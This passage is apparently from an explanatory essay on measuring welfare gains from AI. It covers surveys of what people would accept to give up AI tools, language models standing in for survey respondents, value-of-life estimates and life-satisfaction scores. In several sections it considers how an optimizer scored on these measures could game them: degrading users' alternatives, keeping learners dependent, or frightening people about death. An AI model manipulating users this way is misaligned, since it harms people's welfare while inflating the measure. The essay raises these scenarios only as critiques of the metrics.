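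They also had to convert the monthly value into a yearly one. They multiplied it by twelve, but suggest the result may be too low because giving up AI for a year could be more than twelve times as bad for a person as giving it up for a month. Answers to hypothetical questions about Facebook suggested the opposite, with a year of access worth about ten times as much as a month.

### Real losses and imagined ones

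Nobody in the AI survey risked losing anything. In the earlier Facebook experiments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues told participants that they would carry out one in every 200 choices, and they paid those who gave up Facebook only after checking that they had stayed away for a month. Participants therefore did best by answering honestly. Someone who values a month of Facebook at $30 could miss a $20 gain by refusing $50, or could have to give it up for less than it is worth to them by accepting $10.

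The GDP-B team asked 213 students at a Dutch university for the smallest payment they would accept to go a month without their smartphone cameras. A lottery selected one student in fifty, and the team drew a random price for those selected. If the price was higher than the student's figure, she could receive that amount in return for letting the researchers cover her lenses with signed tape that broke when peeled. Her figure affected whether she was offered the deal but not how much she would be paid, so she had no reason to inflate it. The median was about €68 a month, with a wide confidence interval of €34 to €137. By comparison, a phone's cameras cost an estimated $20 to $35 to make.

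Brynjolfsson found that people valued Facebook more highly when they could really lose access, whereas economists usually worry that people exaggerate when nothing is at stake. It therefore isn't clear whether the estimates for AI are too high or too low. His team's main reply is that any bias should be similar in each survey, so the change between surveys is more reliable than the level. This is less convincing for AI than for a familiar product, because people who have tried a chatbot only a few times may imagine a month without it quite differently once they rely on it for their daily work.

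Even real choices show only what people want when they choose. They do not show whether people would be better off without the service, which experiments on quitting social media have tested directly.

### Income, and goods that replace each other

WTA depends on how much money people have. Someone with very little may accept $50 to give up something that matters greatly to her. In a study with Meta that covered 13 countries, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors offered Facebook users real money to leave for a month and found median valuations from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. This probably doesn't mean Norwegians get five times as much out of Facebook as Romanians do.

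The pattern is weaker within countries. The Meta study found no systematic link between wealth and valuations, and the 2026 survey found only a weak link between income and how much Americans valued AI. Brynjolfsson argues that free digital goods reduce inequality, because a billionaire's search engine is no better than anyone else's. Even if that is right, a total in dollars would still count a Norwegian user five times as much as a Romanian one, which is part of the broader dispute over dollar weights.

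Adding up values for several goods is harder still. Suppose a driver has two equally good map apps. She would give up either one for almost nothing, because she would still have the other, but she might want $40 a month to give up both. Adding the separate values would miss nearly all of that $40. For goods that only work together, adding overstates the total. A person who loses either her phone or its network connection loses all her mobile calls, so each is worth the full value of the calls, and adding them counts that value twice.

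The formula for m avoids this by taking away all the free goods at once, but surveys usually take away one good or category at a time. The 2019 study's medians for eight categories, including search, email, maps and video, add up to more than $32,000 a year. The estimate from a more recent survey of 24 digital categories by Brynjolfsson's team was $900 a month, or $10,800 a year. It allowed for substitution within a category, such as one map app for another, but not between categories such as social media and news.

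Such problems may already affect the AI figures. In preliminary results from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, the median value of ChatGPT alone was $25 a month. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report medians for all AI tools together of $0.52 in December 2024 and $3.39 in July 2025. Losing every tool can't be a smaller loss than losing one, so the differences must come from the samples, the wording or noise. The wording could well matter, because the text of the 2026 paper gives the question as "all AI tools" but the questionnaire in its appendix has "any AI tool", which some respondents may have taken to mean they could switch to another.

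### Letting language models answer

Surveys are expensive, fewer people respond to them, and some who do respond have a chatbot answer for them (see the discussion of wellbeing surveys below). Some economists therefore want to use language models in place of respondents. In *LLM Time Machines*, Collis and two co-authors compared real-stakes Facebook surveys from 2016 to 2024 with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which they told to play people with the same demographic profiles and accept or refuse an offer. The model's median valuations did not differ significantly from the human ones. They suggest using the method to estimate values for past years in which nobody ran a survey, and possibly for future years.

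The human results for 2016 and 2017 had been in print since 2019, so the model in this test may have learned them in training. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* by collecting a newer model's answers before they published their human data. They gave GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories that differed in income, length of life and hardship at work, and asked which life they would prefer. They estimate that the model identified the choice most people would make in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. Its answers implied dollar values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work that were within 50 percent of the human values. This is impressive for a model that had never seen the results, but an error of up to 50 percent would be far too large for a national statistic meant to detect growth of a few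 percent a year.

Other tests have gone less well. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between travel options and calculated the willingness to pay that their choices implied. It was generally higher than human benchmarks, and the researchers could shift it by changing the prompt. A government agency that used such a model could therefore raise its estimate of public welfare by rewording the prompt. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) tested predictions of WTA itself and reports that models did better with detailed personal information than with demographics alone, but that accuracy varied across goods and demographic groups.

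*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good match between models and people in one setting is also weak evidence of a match in another. In a comparison it cites, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects from 156 published experiments, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

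Their remedy is to calibrate the simulated answers against human ones. Suppose researchers put the same offers to 300 people and to a model simulating those people, and the model's average answer is $20 higher than the people's. They can then simulate thousands more people and subtract $20 from the result, with a margin of error that reflects the size of the human sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that simulated answers alone had biases of 24 to 86 percent, and that correcting them with human data reduced this to below 5 percent. But calibration requires human answers about the same kind of good in the same period. No such answers exist for future years or for past years that nobody surveyed, which is where simulation would be most useful.

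### When the alternatives disappear

Even an honest answer can mislead, because willingness to accept (WTA) is the difference between life with a good and life without it, and that difference can grow either because life with the good gets better or because life without it gets worse. For example, if a person's life is worth 100 on some scale with an AI tool and 80 with the next best alternative, the difference is 20.

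| | With the tool | Without it | WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The tool improves | 110 | 80 | 30 |
| The fallback gets worse instead | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Improving the tool raises both her WTA and her welfare by 10. Ruining the fallback raises her WTA by 70 without improving her welfare, and leaves her much worse off if the tool ever fails. An optimizer scored on WTA would therefore gain far more by ruining the fallback.

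There is some evidence that people's answers depend on their alternatives. The 2019 Facebook study found that people who also used Instagram or YouTube valued Facebook significantly less than people who didn't. Users of several services may differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if the services can replace each other. A company scored on WTA could therefore raise its score by buying a rival and shutting it down, or by making it hard for users to move their files and contacts elsewhere.

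The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose human translators still work near the town with free software and charge $6 a document. If the software vanished, residents would buy 40 translations and get a surplus of $80, so they would need $500 − $80 = $420 a day to give the software up. Then the translators, who have few customers left, move away. The residents' WTA rises to $500, although they still translate the same 100 documents. A statistician who ran the survey after the translators left would overstate the gain from the software by $80, the surplus that residents used to get from the translators.

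The GDP-B team replies that GDP already records the fall in value of goods that digital products have driven out. But GDP records only the lost spending, which in the town was $240 a day. It never included the $80 of surplus, so it can't record that loss. Losses are even harder to account for when people never paid for the service directly. If a tax office closes its public counter and refers everyone to a chatbot, the chatbot's measured value rises by whatever the counter was worth to the people who relied on it.

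People can also lose the skills they would fall back on. An accountant who hasn't written a report without AI for five years may find it much harder to write one than she used to, and will want more money to give the tool up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list the "loss or gain of expertise" among the effects their estimate doesn't cover. The estimate does include these effects, but with the wrong sign, because losing skills through using AI raises the amount people would need to be paid to give it up, and gaining skills lowers it. A language tutor that taught its students so well that they no longer needed it would end up with a WTA of zero, while one that kept them dependent on it for life would have a high WTA.

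AI's measured value rose from $98 to $124.50 a month over eight months, but nobody knows how much of the rise came from people's alternatives to AI getting worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the rise is unsurprising given how much the models improved, and over such a short period that improvement probably explains most of it. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, but people may use AI often because they benefit from it or because they have come to depend on it. The researchers didn't ask respondents what they would do without AI.

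Future surveys could ask people how well they manage tasks without the tools, and researchers could test this from time to time. Researchers could also compare all of today's services with those of an earlier year by offering people money to live for a month with only what was available in, say, 2020. Surveys about services provided by staff would have to start before the counters and branches close, while users can still say what those services are worth to them.

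## Inferring welfare from what people pay to avoid a risk of death

The banker Nathan Rothschild died in 1836, aged 58, of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today. Trammell and Jones, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, call him the richest person in the world in the 1830s. Marginal Revolution's *Who was the wealthiest man in the world in the 1830s?* (2024) instead names Wu Bingjian, a merchant in Canton. Neither man could have bought antibiotics, which didn't exist yet. Rothschild could buy more of anything that did exist, but a sixteenth horse and carriage would have done little for him. Trammell and Jones conclude that in the long run lives improve mainly because people invent new or better products.

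Trammell and Jones infer welfare from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Someone who dies loses everything that makes life good, so this single choice depends on all of it, including things nobody buys, such as political freedom and a stable climate. GDP-B, by contrast, values new goods one at a time.

### What dangerous jobs pay

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Economists often estimate it from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives a VSL of $10 million. Together, 10,000 workers in the riskier job receive an extra $10 million a year for one additional expected death. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance which worker will die. The VSL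 doesn't imply that people would accept $10 million to die for certain, which hardly anyone would do.

Real jobs that differ in risk also differ in other ways. The safest jobs tend to be the best paid, because people who can earn more give up some of that extra pay for safety. Economists therefore use regression to compare workers who are similar apart from the risks they face. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life*, produced the first nationwide American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) for more than one date, covering every tenth year from 1940 to 1980. They found that VSL rose by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for each 1 percent rise in national income per person.

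Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, so it counts a safer junction that is expected to prevent one death as a $14.2 million benefit.

### From the value of a life to growth in welfare

VSL is in dollars, and what a dollar can do for a person changes over time. Suppose a worker expects the rest of her life to bring her 1,000,000 units of utility (the economist's term for how good something is for a person), with death counting as zero. Suppose also that one more dollar of spending would bring her 0.1 units. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death costs her 100 units on average, and she would pay $1,000 to avoid it. Her VSL is 1,000,000 ÷ 0.1 = $10 million. In general,

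VSL = W / u′

where W is lifetime utility from now on and u′ is the marginal utility of spending, the good that one more dollar would do.

If her VSL doubles, her life may have become twice as good, or a dollar may do her half as much good as before. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to tell these apart. Someone who plans her finances well saves until a dollar does her as much good saved as spent. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent, and she gives next year's utility 1 percent less weight simply because it comes later, which economists call time preference. A dollar saved becomes $1.05, so she will be content with her plan only if a dollar will do her about 4 percent less good next year than now. If she expected a smaller drop, she would save more. Marginal utility therefore grows at the rate of time preference minus the interest rate, here −4 percent a year. Since W = VSL × u′, the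 growth rates add up:

growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + time preference − interest rate

She may die before she can spend her savings. Trammell and Jones assume she can buy a fair annuity, which exactly offsets this risk by paying survivors extra out of the savings of those who die. Without annuities, estimated growth in utility is about one percentage point a year higher.

The formula needs no price index, so nobody has to decide how many 1940 telephones a smartphone is worth. Inflation enters the formula twice and cancels out. If all prices and wages rise 3 percent a year faster and people expect it, VSL in dollars grows 3 points faster and lenders ask for 3 points more interest. In the American data for 1940 to 2024, VSL grew 6.0 percent a year at current prices and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. After adjustment for inflation, the figures are 2.2 and 0.9, and the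 gap is 1.3 points either way. The formula also avoids the problem of the food and the string quartets. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that this problem affects every index built on real consumption, including Jones and Klenow's broader measure of welfare.

### Better lives since 1940, but by how much?

For the United States, Trammell and Jones combine Costa and Kahn's VSL estimates for 1940 to 1980 with the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. Growth of 6.0 percent a year implies a VSL of roughly $100,000 in 1940, in 1940 dollars. With a time preference rate of 1 percent, lifetime utility grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3 percent a year, or 6.9-fold over the 84 years. These figures come from preliminary slides from March 2026. Another version in the slides assumes that VSL rose in proportion to income, and gives a 5.1-fold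 increase in lifetime utility. The abstract of the later working paper gives the increase as "more than a factor of five".

The conventional method gives about a doubling of welfare. It applies a fixed formula with steeply diminishing returns, such as the logarithm of spending divided by $1,000, to real consumption per head. If a person's spending rises from $10,000 to $50,000 a year, their measured welfare rises from 2.3 to 3.9, or 70 percent. Because the formula stays the same, it assumes that a given real sum bought as good a life in 1940 as it does now. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, an earlier version of the argument, finds this hard to believe over long periods, since most people would be worse off with even unlimited quantities of what was for sale in London in 1500 than with enough of what was for sale there in 2025.

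Separate evidence also suggests that conventional figures understate the gains. City Journal reports that two MIT researchers used AI to read millions of product listings from nearly a century of Sears catalogues. After adjusting for quality, they found that Americans' consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with about 10-fold when measured using existing price indexes.

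The results for individual decades are much less regular than the average. All figures are percentages per year, and time preference is 1 percent in every row. Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Period | Growth in VSL | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
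| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

This method implies that utility rose by a factor of 2.7 in the 1940s and that American lives improved nine times as fast in that decade as in the 1950s, which is hard to believe. The 1940s are a difficult decade for the method. Young men in 1940 may have expected to be drafted and killed, which would have lowered the value they put on their futures, and the Federal Reserve held interest rates down for most of the decade so that the government could borrow cheaply. Trammell replies that even without 1940, lifetime utility more than tripled between 1950 and 1980.

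On these figures, lifetime utility reached nearly nine times its 1940 level by 1980 and has since fallen by about a fifth, even though the internet, the smartphone and AI arrived in that time. The fall may not be real, because the estimates being compared were produced in different ways. Costa and Kahn's estimates are for men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education, whereas the government uses one figure for all ages and both sexes. If we assume that VSL follows income throughout, lifetime utility rises after 1980, from 4.2 to 5.1 times its 1940 level.

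Another weakness of the government's figure is that since 2012 it has changed only with prices and real incomes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* took a VSL of $9.1 million for 2012 from published studies and assumed that it would then rise 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in real income. So if a free chatbot made everyone's life better without raising anyone's income, the official VSL would not change. Trammell doubted from the start that extending the calculation to the present with government figures would teach us much.

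### The interest rate can reverse the result

The estimates also depend heavily on which interest rate is used to represent people's saving decisions. Trammell and Jones start from the rate on Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government). Investors accept a low return on Treasury bills because they are safe and easy to sell, so Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate in their baseline. Over 84 years, each further percentage point divides the estimated rise by about 2.3. The table shows lifetime utility in 2024 as a multiple of its 1940 level.

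| Interest rate | Costa and Kahn's series | VSL in proportion to income |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| Plus 1 point (baseline) | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Plus 2 points | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Plus 3 points | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Plus 4 points | 0.6 | 0.4 |

(The bottom two figures for Costa and Kahn's series are calculated here from the formula.) With a rate four points above the Treasury bill rate, a fivefold rise becomes a fall of more than half, as Trammell and Jones acknowledge in their abstract. Four points is a large gap but not an absurd one, since shares have returned several points more than Treasury bills over the long run, and a household paying off a credit card earns a far higher return than that. Trammell and Jones say they are still working on how to handle risk, and that some standard evidence from finance can make utility growth negative.

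The case for large gains is stronger for the years before 1980. Trammell replaced the Treasury bill rate with an imaginary risk-free investment that paid about 7 percent a year, and set time preference to zero. Lifetime utility still rose 61 percent between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46 percent under a generous version of the conventional method. Conventional figures therefore probably understate how much lives improved in those decades, but the sevenfold figure is too fragile to rely on.

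### Other reasons to pay more for safety

Even a perfectly measured rise in VSL might not mean that life had improved. W is how much better living seems to people than dying, so it also rises if death comes to seem worse. Trammell suggests that people may have stopped believing in Heaven, or started to care more about staying alive for the sake of others. People may also have changed their minds about the risks. If miners once underestimated the dangers of coal mining and later learned the truth, they would have demanded more pay without valuing their lives any more than before. The two-part essay *The Rising Premium of Life* argues more broadly that people now value survival far more than their ancestors did. Its second part lists COVID lockdowns, anxious parenting and soaring healthcare costs among the results.

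Better lives could explain part of such a shift, since people with more to lose have good reason to be careful. But we can't tell from VSL alone how much. Trammell thinks the gap between his estimates and the conventional ones is too large for any one explanation, and he became slightly more confident in all of the explanations.

The formula can also go wrong when events surprise savers, because interest rates reflect the change in marginal utility that people anticipate. Trammell argues that savers' mistakes should average out over many years if they aren't biased in one direction. That is less reassuring for a single large surprise, which rapid automation might be. If AI suddenly gave people exciting new things to buy, an extra dollar would do them more good than they had expected, and the formula would understate their gain. Trammell notes that VSL could fall if new goods raised the value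 of an extra dollar by more than they raised the value of life.

*Health Risk and the Value of Life* describes a woman who learns that she has cancer. Her shorter life expectancy lowers her lifetime utility, which reduces her value of a statistical life (VSL). But she also has less reason to save, so she spends more now. An extra dollar then does her less good, which raises her VSL. If the second effect is larger, the diagnosis raises her VSL overall.

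Comparisons between people are harder still, because interest rates only help with changes over time. Suppose a rich worker and a poor one both expect 1,000,000 units of utility from the rest of their lives, but an extra dollar brings the rich worker 0.1 units and the poor one 0.5. Their VSLs are $10 million and $2 million, although their lives are equally good. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2015) similarly argue that people with a higher VSL don't necessarily value their own lives more. Comparisons between age groups have the same problem. Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, notes that VSL and consumption both rise and then fall over the course of a life, peaking around middle age, when reported happiness is lowest. Part of the explanation may be that middle-aged people have more money to pay with.

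### If machines do the dangerous work

Trammell and Jones hope that the value of a statistical life (VSL) will reflect benefits of AI that GDP misses, and in principle it should. If free software makes people's lives better, they have more to lose by dying, even though they pay nothing for it.

Automation could remove the evidence for these estimates, though no one has observed this. If robots took over mining, roofing and logging, economists would have few dangerous jobs left to compare with safe ones. The people still doing such work might also be unusual, perhaps because they enjoy risk. Economists could turn to what people pay for safer cars or better medical care, but these prices may fall too. If a free treatment removes a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, nearly everyone will take it, and their choice shows only that they place some value on their lives. Researchers could still ask people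 what they would pay, though this has the weaknesses of all hypothetical questions.

Concentrated wealth would cause another problem, because the formula combines VSL estimated from workers with an interest rate that reflects the choices of savers, and treats the two groups as one typical person. If most people lived on benefits and a few owners did nearly all the saving, we could infer from interest rates how much an extra dollar was worth to the owners, but very little about anyone else.

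### How to raise the score by frightening people

An optimizer scored on this formula could try to make people more afraid of dying. Suppose workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a campaign of alarming stories convinces them that the risk is 2 in 10,000, so they demand $2,000. Statisticians who divide that by the true risk get a VSL of $20 million instead of $10 million. If the campaign took ten years, it would add about seven percentage points a year to measured growth in welfare, although the workers would be more anxious and no safer. Persuading people that nothing awaits them after death, or that their families could not cope without them, might also raise the VSL.

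An AI system that talks to millions of people every day could change how they think about dying, even though nobody can make death itself worse the way a company can ruin the alternatives to its product.

A government could also raise measured lifetime utility by holding interest rates down. As long as VSL doesn't change in response, each percentage point off interest rates adds a percentage point a year to the measure's growth, so keeping rates one point lower for ten years would raise the measure by about 10 percent. Where an agency updates VSL in line with income, as the US Department of Transportation does, anything that inflates recorded income also inflates VSL.

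VSL can also rise when people have less worth buying. Suppose an optimizer withdraws some much-loved goods, and the lifetime utility of the worker with 1,000,000 units drops to 950,000. With less to spend money on, she gets only 0.08 units from an extra dollar instead of 0.1, so her VSL rises from $10 million to about $11.9 million. Because savers did not expect the withdrawal, earlier interest rates did not reflect the fall in the utility of an extra dollar, and the formula would show a 19 percent rise in her welfare even though it had fallen by 5 percent.

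## Asking people how their lives are going

A worker who loses some of her favourite goods may demand more pay for a dangerous job than before, so a measure based on her choices can rise as her life gets worse. If a researcher asked how satisfied she was with her life, she would probably give a lower number. Life satisfaction is a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. Economists such as Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve want governments to judge policies mainly by their effect on these ratings.

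The case for asking people to rate their lives gets stronger as prices fall. A rating doesn't depend on prices, so free translation software counts as much as a paid translator if it does a person as much good. Nobody has to draw up a list of what matters either, because each person considers whatever matters to her, including her marriage, her health and the noise from the road.

The ratings also correlate with things researchers can check. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) lists findings that more satisfied people smile more, have fewer problems at work, commit suicide less often and live longer. Some of this must be because good health makes people more satisfied. But ratings also predict what people do later. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) cites earlier work in which people's satisfaction with areas of life such as their jobs and housing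 predicted whether they would later leave them.

Surveys can also detect losses that don't show up in income. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports the usual pattern that unemployed people are less satisfied than others, after controlling for household income. If machines took people's jobs and the government replaced their wages in full, a survey might well show a loss that income statistics would not.

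### Satisfaction, feeling and purpose

Researchers distinguish between life satisfaction, how people feel at a given moment, and eudaimonia, the ancient Greek idea of a good and virtuous life. Surveys usually approximate eudaimonia by asking whether people find what they do worthwhile. A nurse working nights in an epidemic may feel exhausted and anxious but be sure her work is worthwhile. Someone living on a generous basic income with unlimited free entertainment might have pleasant days but see little point in them. If automation makes lives like this common, which question surveys ask will matter more than it does now.

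Most quantitative research on wellbeing uses life satisfaction. Frey and Gallus explain that it is more stable than a passing emotion and doesn't require researchers to decide what makes a life virtuous. The UK's Office for National Statistics includes it among seven headline measures of national wellbeing that it updates every quarter.

### What the UK Treasury pays for a point

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY, in 2019 prices. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the recommended range as £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury based the lower figure on the value it already gave to a year of life in full health, and the higher on research into how much income it takes to raise people's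 life satisfaction. According to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, and the Chancellor cited the 2021 version and announced no new value.

Suppose a council could save £600,000 a year by closing its staffed counters and sending everyone to a chatbot. Most residents wouldn't mind, but 1,000 regular visitors would each lose 0.1 points of life satisfaction. The council could then spend the savings on weekly visits to 500 isolated people, which would raise their satisfaction by 0.4 points each.

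| Use of £600,000 | People affected | Gain per person | WELLBYs | Value at £13,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the counters | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | £1.3 million |
| Close them and fund visits | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | £2.6 million |
| Close them and cut taxes | All taxpayers | – | – | £0.6 million |

The visits produce twice as many WELLBYs as the counters, so they are the better choice whatever a WELLBY is worth. The council needs the Treasury's figure only to compare either service with a tax cut, and both are better than a tax cut even at £10,000 per WELLBY.

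The 0.1 is hard to measure. Life satisfaction typically varies between people by around two points, so to reliably detect an average difference of 0.1 by surveying two random groups once, the council would need more than 6,000 people in each. It has only 1,000 regular visitors. Surveying the same people before and after would help, but in practice officials often have to borrow an estimate from a study of something similar.

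To value policies that save lives, officials also have to decide which score is as bad as being dead. If it is 0, an extra year at a score of 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs, or £91,000. If it is 2, the same year is worth 5 WELLBYs, or £65,000.

### When people use the scale differently

All these sums assume that a point means the same thing whoever reports it. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, they showed people circles in different shades of grey and asked how dark each one was on a scale from 0 to 100. Since everyone saw the same circles, differences in the ratings came mostly from how people used the scale.

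They found that two numbers describe well how a person uses the scale. A "shifter" raises or lowers all her answers, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or bunches them together. Suppose the average person rates three circles 20, 50 and 80. Ana rates them 30, 60 and 90, so her answers run 10 points high. Ben rates them 35, 50 and 65, so he uses only half as much of the scale. If Ana then reports a life satisfaction of 80 and Ben reports 65, their answers convert to 70 and 80 on the average person's scale, which puts Ben above Ana even though he reported the lower number.

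A few circles are not enough to correct any one person's score, so Benjamin and colleagues correct group averages and statistical relationships. In a sample of 3,358 workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, the correction hardly changed which kinds of people were more satisfied with their lives, but it made more difference for anxiety. Different groups use the scale in much the same way around 70, the approximate average for life satisfaction, but use it differently around 55, the approximate average for being free of anxiety.

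The correction had its largest effect on inequality, cutting the measured variance of wellbeing by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error in people's answers, and only a fifth from adjusting for differences in how they used the scale. The sample was not representative. Circles can also reveal only the habits people bring to every scale, not any that are specific to rating their own lives. Those general habits made up about three fifths of the differences in scale use.

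### Whether ranked answers can be averaged

Even if everyone used the scale identically, the steps between scores might not be equal. Suppose two people in one town both answer 6, and two people in another answer 3 and 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the steps near the top are larger, so that an 8 stands for 12 units of satisfaction while a 3 and a 6 stand for 3 and 6, the second town has the higher average, 7.5 against 6. Both readings are consistent with the answers, which only rank people.

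In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that stretching the happiness scale could reverse most comparisons of average happiness. A comparison could not be reversed this way if, at every possible level of happiness, one group had at least as large a share of people above that level as the other. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the conditions for such a comparison were not met.

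One reply is that the steps between scores don't have to be exactly equal. *A Happy Probability*, a 2024 working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, argues that researchers should ask how close to equal they are, since a small departure may make no practical difference. To measure this, Kaiser and Lepinteur had 1,127 British and American adults rate their life satisfaction and then place markers for the scores along a line, so that the gaps matched how they had understood the scale. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means the whole scale is a single jump, the average was about 0.17. Other methods gave mostly similar or smaller figures.

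Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. If the scores show only order, about 60 percent of the results can change sign under some spacing of the steps. If the spacing has to be about as uneven as people's real use of the scale, the figure falls to about 25 percent. Each reversal requires the spacing least favourable to that result, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of the results are wrong. Precise estimates were much less likely to be reversible, as were those from natural experiments, in which an outside event affects one group but not a similar one.

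Bond and Lang therefore seem too pessimistic about whether we can tell if something raises or lowers satisfaction, but their doubts carry more weight when the question is by how much. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the amount of extra income needed to make up for being out of work varied substantially under plausible spacings of the scale. This is a problem for the WELLBY, which counts every one-point step equally. If a rise in income moves poor people from 4 to 5 and a new service moves others from 8 to 9, both help however the steps are spaced. But if the upper step is twice as large as the lower one, the service is worth twice as much money as the survey scores imply. The upper end of the Treasury's range comes from comparing satisfaction with income in this way.

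### How rising expectations can hide a gain

The meaning of a score may also change over time. Suppose a woman scores her life out of 10 by comparing it with the best life she can imagine. In 2025 her life is worth 70 on some fixed scale and the best she can imagine is worth 100, so she answers 7. Ten years later AI has improved her healthcare and given her more free time, but it has also led her to imagine a better life than she could before, so a 7 would now stand for a better life than it did in 2025.

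| | Her life, on a fixed scale | Best life she can imagine | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70 | 100 | 7 |
| 2035 | 84 | 120 | 7 |
| 2035, if her hopes rise further | 84 | 140 | 6 |

In the second row, her life has improved by 20 percent, but the survey shows no change. On her 2025 scale she would have answered 8.4, so if a million people were like her, the Treasury's method would miss 1.4 million WELLBYs a year, worth £18.2 billion. In the third row, the survey shows a decline.

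The polling company Gallup asks people to rate their lives on a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them. *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010* (Witters, 2026) reports that the share of American adults under 30 whom Gallup classes as "thriving" is 20 points below its 2010 high. The share is now 44 percent, according to *Fewer young Americans are 'thriving,' poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). Young people's lives may have got worse, or social media may have raised their idea of the best possible life. The ratings would look the same either way, so they can't show whether young people's standards have risen.

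*Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking people to re-rate their earlier lives by their present standards. In 2035 the woman would rate her 2025 life at about 5.8 out of 10 (70/120), which reveals a gain of 1.2 points. But people may misremember the past, and some like to think they have made progress.

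Calibration questions that ask people to rate the darkness of grey circles wouldn't show whether expectations had risen, because people can come to expect more from life without seeing the circles differently. Researchers could instead describe an invented person's life and see whether the public rates it lower in 2035 than in 2025. Benjamin and colleagues include some descriptions like this in their survey, but they warn that people fill in missing details from their own circumstances. For example, people told that "she lives in a small flat" may picture a different flat in 2035 than they would have in 2025.

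Better questions can't settle a further disagreement about welfare. If the woman is just as content as before and has only changed what she means by a 7, her lower answer is a measurement error. But if she now feels frustrated because she can picture a much better life, her lower answer may be right. People can also get used to good or bad conditions until they feel much as they did before. Some philosophers take this as a reason to measure what people are able to do instead of how they feel. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a change in how people use the scale can look exactly like getting used to conditions in this way.

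### AI use and reported wellbeing

Most recent evidence on AI concerns loneliness, one part of wellbeing, rather than life satisfaction. In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68 percent had asked AI for advice, 33 percent had used it as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

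The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The correlation could appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people were lonely before chatbots existed, and that half of the lonely ones and 26 percent of the others start using an AI companion. That makes 332 users, close to Gallup's 33 percent. Of those users, 45 percent would be lonely, compared with 22 percent of everyone else.

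Other differences between young people may matter more. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that the Gallup study links wellbeing more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. National trends are also a poor guide to cause. In Australia, YouGov's *Latest study on chatbot use in Australia* (2026) found that loneliness fell from 39 to 29 percent in eight months, while people increasingly used chatbots in personal ways.

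Following the same people over time gives somewhat better evidence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) covers more than 2,000 adults over twelve months. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an evidence summary on an app company's website, Moen (2026) reports that people who used social chatbots more were lonelier later, and that lonelier people later used chatbots more. But in short experiments, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. A government that measured only how people felt right after a chat could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that waited a few months.

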